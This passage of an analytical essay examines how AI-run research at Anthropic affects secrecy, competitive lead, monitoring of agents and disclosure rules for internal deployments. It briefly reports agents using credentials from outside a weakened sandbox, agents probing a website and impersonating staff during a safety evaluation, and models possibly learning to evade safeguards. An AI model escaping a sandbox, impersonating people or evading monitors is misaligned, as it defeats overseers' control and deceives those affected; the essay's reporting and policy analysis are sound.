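This makes protecting weights more urgent, and Anthropic seems to agree. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company planned to make its models harder to steal by the time its research became twice as fast. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, says Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better secure its weights.

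Model weights are easier to guard than ideas, so a laboratory may be able to protect more of its advantage if that advantage depends more on its model and less on what its staff know. But a new method that the model writes down would still be easy to leak, because it would fit in a short message.

### Fewer people who know

Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, as The Decoder, a technology news site, reports. Secrecy would be easier in such a company. A 1% yearly risk per person gave a 63% chance of a leak with 100 people. If ten people and their agents could do the same work, the chance would be much lower:

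chance of a leak = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

Unlike human researchers, AI agents don't take jobs with competitors or chat at conferences. A company can record everything they write, control what each one sees and delete its working notes when it finishes. Dividing the work into strict compartments might drive human researchers away, but it would have far fewer drawbacks with AI agents. Anthropic already checks every action on its main platform before the agent carries it out. In August its monitor blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Anthropic built the system to catch dangerous behaviour, but a company could use similar records to look for leaks.

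Agents could also leak secrets in ways that people wouldn't. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. In November Epoch AI disclosed that agents taking part in another organisation's safety evaluation had probed its website and impersonated staff. An agent that contacts outsiders like this could reveal a method without anyone intending it to. A hacker who took over an agent with wide access might also learn more than any employee knows.

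When AI systems do the research, fewer people have to keep a project secret, which also means fewer people could report misuse. Anthropic's second monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at only about 50 of the most urgent. If ten people supervise a secret project and all of them want to misuse it, the AI agents' records may be the only evidence, and those ten people may control the records.

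### Discovering faster than others can copy

A leader's advantage in methods depends on how fast it makes progress and how long rivals take to copy that progress:

lead in methods = leader's pace × time rivals need to copy

Suppose copying takes four months, and ordinary progress halves the compute needed for a given result every eight months. If AI speeds up the leader's research but not the copying, the lead grows as follows.

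| Leader's pace | Ordinary progress made in four months | Equivalent advantage in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 months' worth | 1.4-fold |
| Twice as fast | 8 months' worth | 2-fold |
| Three times as fast | 12 months' worth | 2.8-fold |

A rival that copies everything four months later would therefore fall further behind, even though secrets last no longer than before. But rivals have AI agents too, and if these cut the copying time to two months, a developer working twice as fast would again lead by four months' worth of ordinary progress. METR measured benchmark scores rather than the efficiency of methods, so its estimate can't be used directly in this calculation.

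Judging by released models, no developer has yet pulled far ahead of the others. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, just behind the joint leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI. They also report that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones at cybersecurity. Neither comparison covers unreleased models, where a developer could have a larger lead.

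### Reasons to expect less

Agents need computing power to run and to test their ideas, and developers with few chips still can't run the largest tests. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. METR found that compute hadn't grown unusually fast during the acceleration, but it was still growing. Agents might have achieved much less without that growth.

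People may also slow research down. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. If review still took 20% of the original time, research could become at most five times as fast, even if AI made everything else instantaneous.

New methods may also become harder to find. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation takes the same amount of work, the next will take six months and the one after that three. If each takes twice as much work as the last, every generation will still take 12 months. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but that its view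 of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in that conclusion. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much Anthropic's models have improved at research.

Methods can still leak through staff and products when AI systems do the research. Engineers who supervise agents can change employers, and rivals can distil any model they can use. A laboratory can stop customers from distilling its best model by keeping the model to itself, but then it can't sell access.

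### Control before release

Many government controls on finished systems concern customers. The licence order of June 2026, for instance, stopped the public from using Fable 5 only after the model had been released. METR's study included three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training between July and October. A company could use such a model to develop new methods for months before any customer saw it. If the concern is how fast AGI arrives, the date when a laboratory starts using a model for research matters more than the release date.

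At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable, though it could use the model for safety and security work immediately. He also asked Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. The three unreleased models finished training roughly a month or two apart, so the longer wait might be longer than the interval between models. It could slow the development of new methods considerably, whereas a 14-day wait would have a fairly small effect.

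The rule governs know-how by restricting the use of a finished system. That makes it easier to enforce than a ban on ideas, because an inspector could check which model ran on which chips and when. But Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work. An agent told to make a model more reliable might also find a better training method during the 14 days.

### What laboratories should disclose

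Outsiders can't judge how much AI progress has sped up from released models alone. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, and METR's estimate was higher because it included models that weren't public.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what companies should report about models they use for important internal work, including models they also sell. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

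| What the developer reports | What outsiders could learn | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| How internal models differ from public ones | Whether a sudden jump in ability has occurred | Rivals may speed up |
| Share of computing power used by internal models | How quickly research is becoming automated | It reveals strategy and may intensify a race |
| How long models work without human direction, and how many changes to training code experts review | How far a fault could spread unnoticed | It may reveal how the company works |
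| Safeguards and how the company tested them | Whether protection matches the risk | Attackers, or the models themselves, may learn to evade them |

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a summary and send sensitive details privately to regulators and independent evaluators. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, provides for confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to describe how they use a model to develop other models. But Charnock and colleagues find that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what companies should disclose about internal use.

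METR's study shows how difficult it is to describe AI-run research without also revealing how to do it. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that a full account would have been commercially sensitive and might have given others "a roadmap". The method for organising thousands of agents into a productive research team is itself valuable know-how, and publishing it could help rivals catch up sooner.

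The speed of research and the rules for supervising agents are safer to publish than the techniques behind the speed-up. Rivals could learn from even a bare figure that a large speed-up is possible, but they already have strong reasons to suspect that. A disclosure rule could therefore require companies to publish the pace of progress, the limits on what agents may do and the share of agents' work that people review, while evaluators examine the methods in private. METR could also say which of its conclusions depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed, so readers would at least know which ones they had to take on trust.

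Someone also has to check what companies report. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can later use their published safety frameworks against them. That is less reassuring when no outsider has seen the model. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders didn't see the original date for Anthropic's next training run or independent proof that the company had postponed it. Evaluators with access to the training schedule and the agents' logs could check both the delay and the 14-day wait without publishing any methods.
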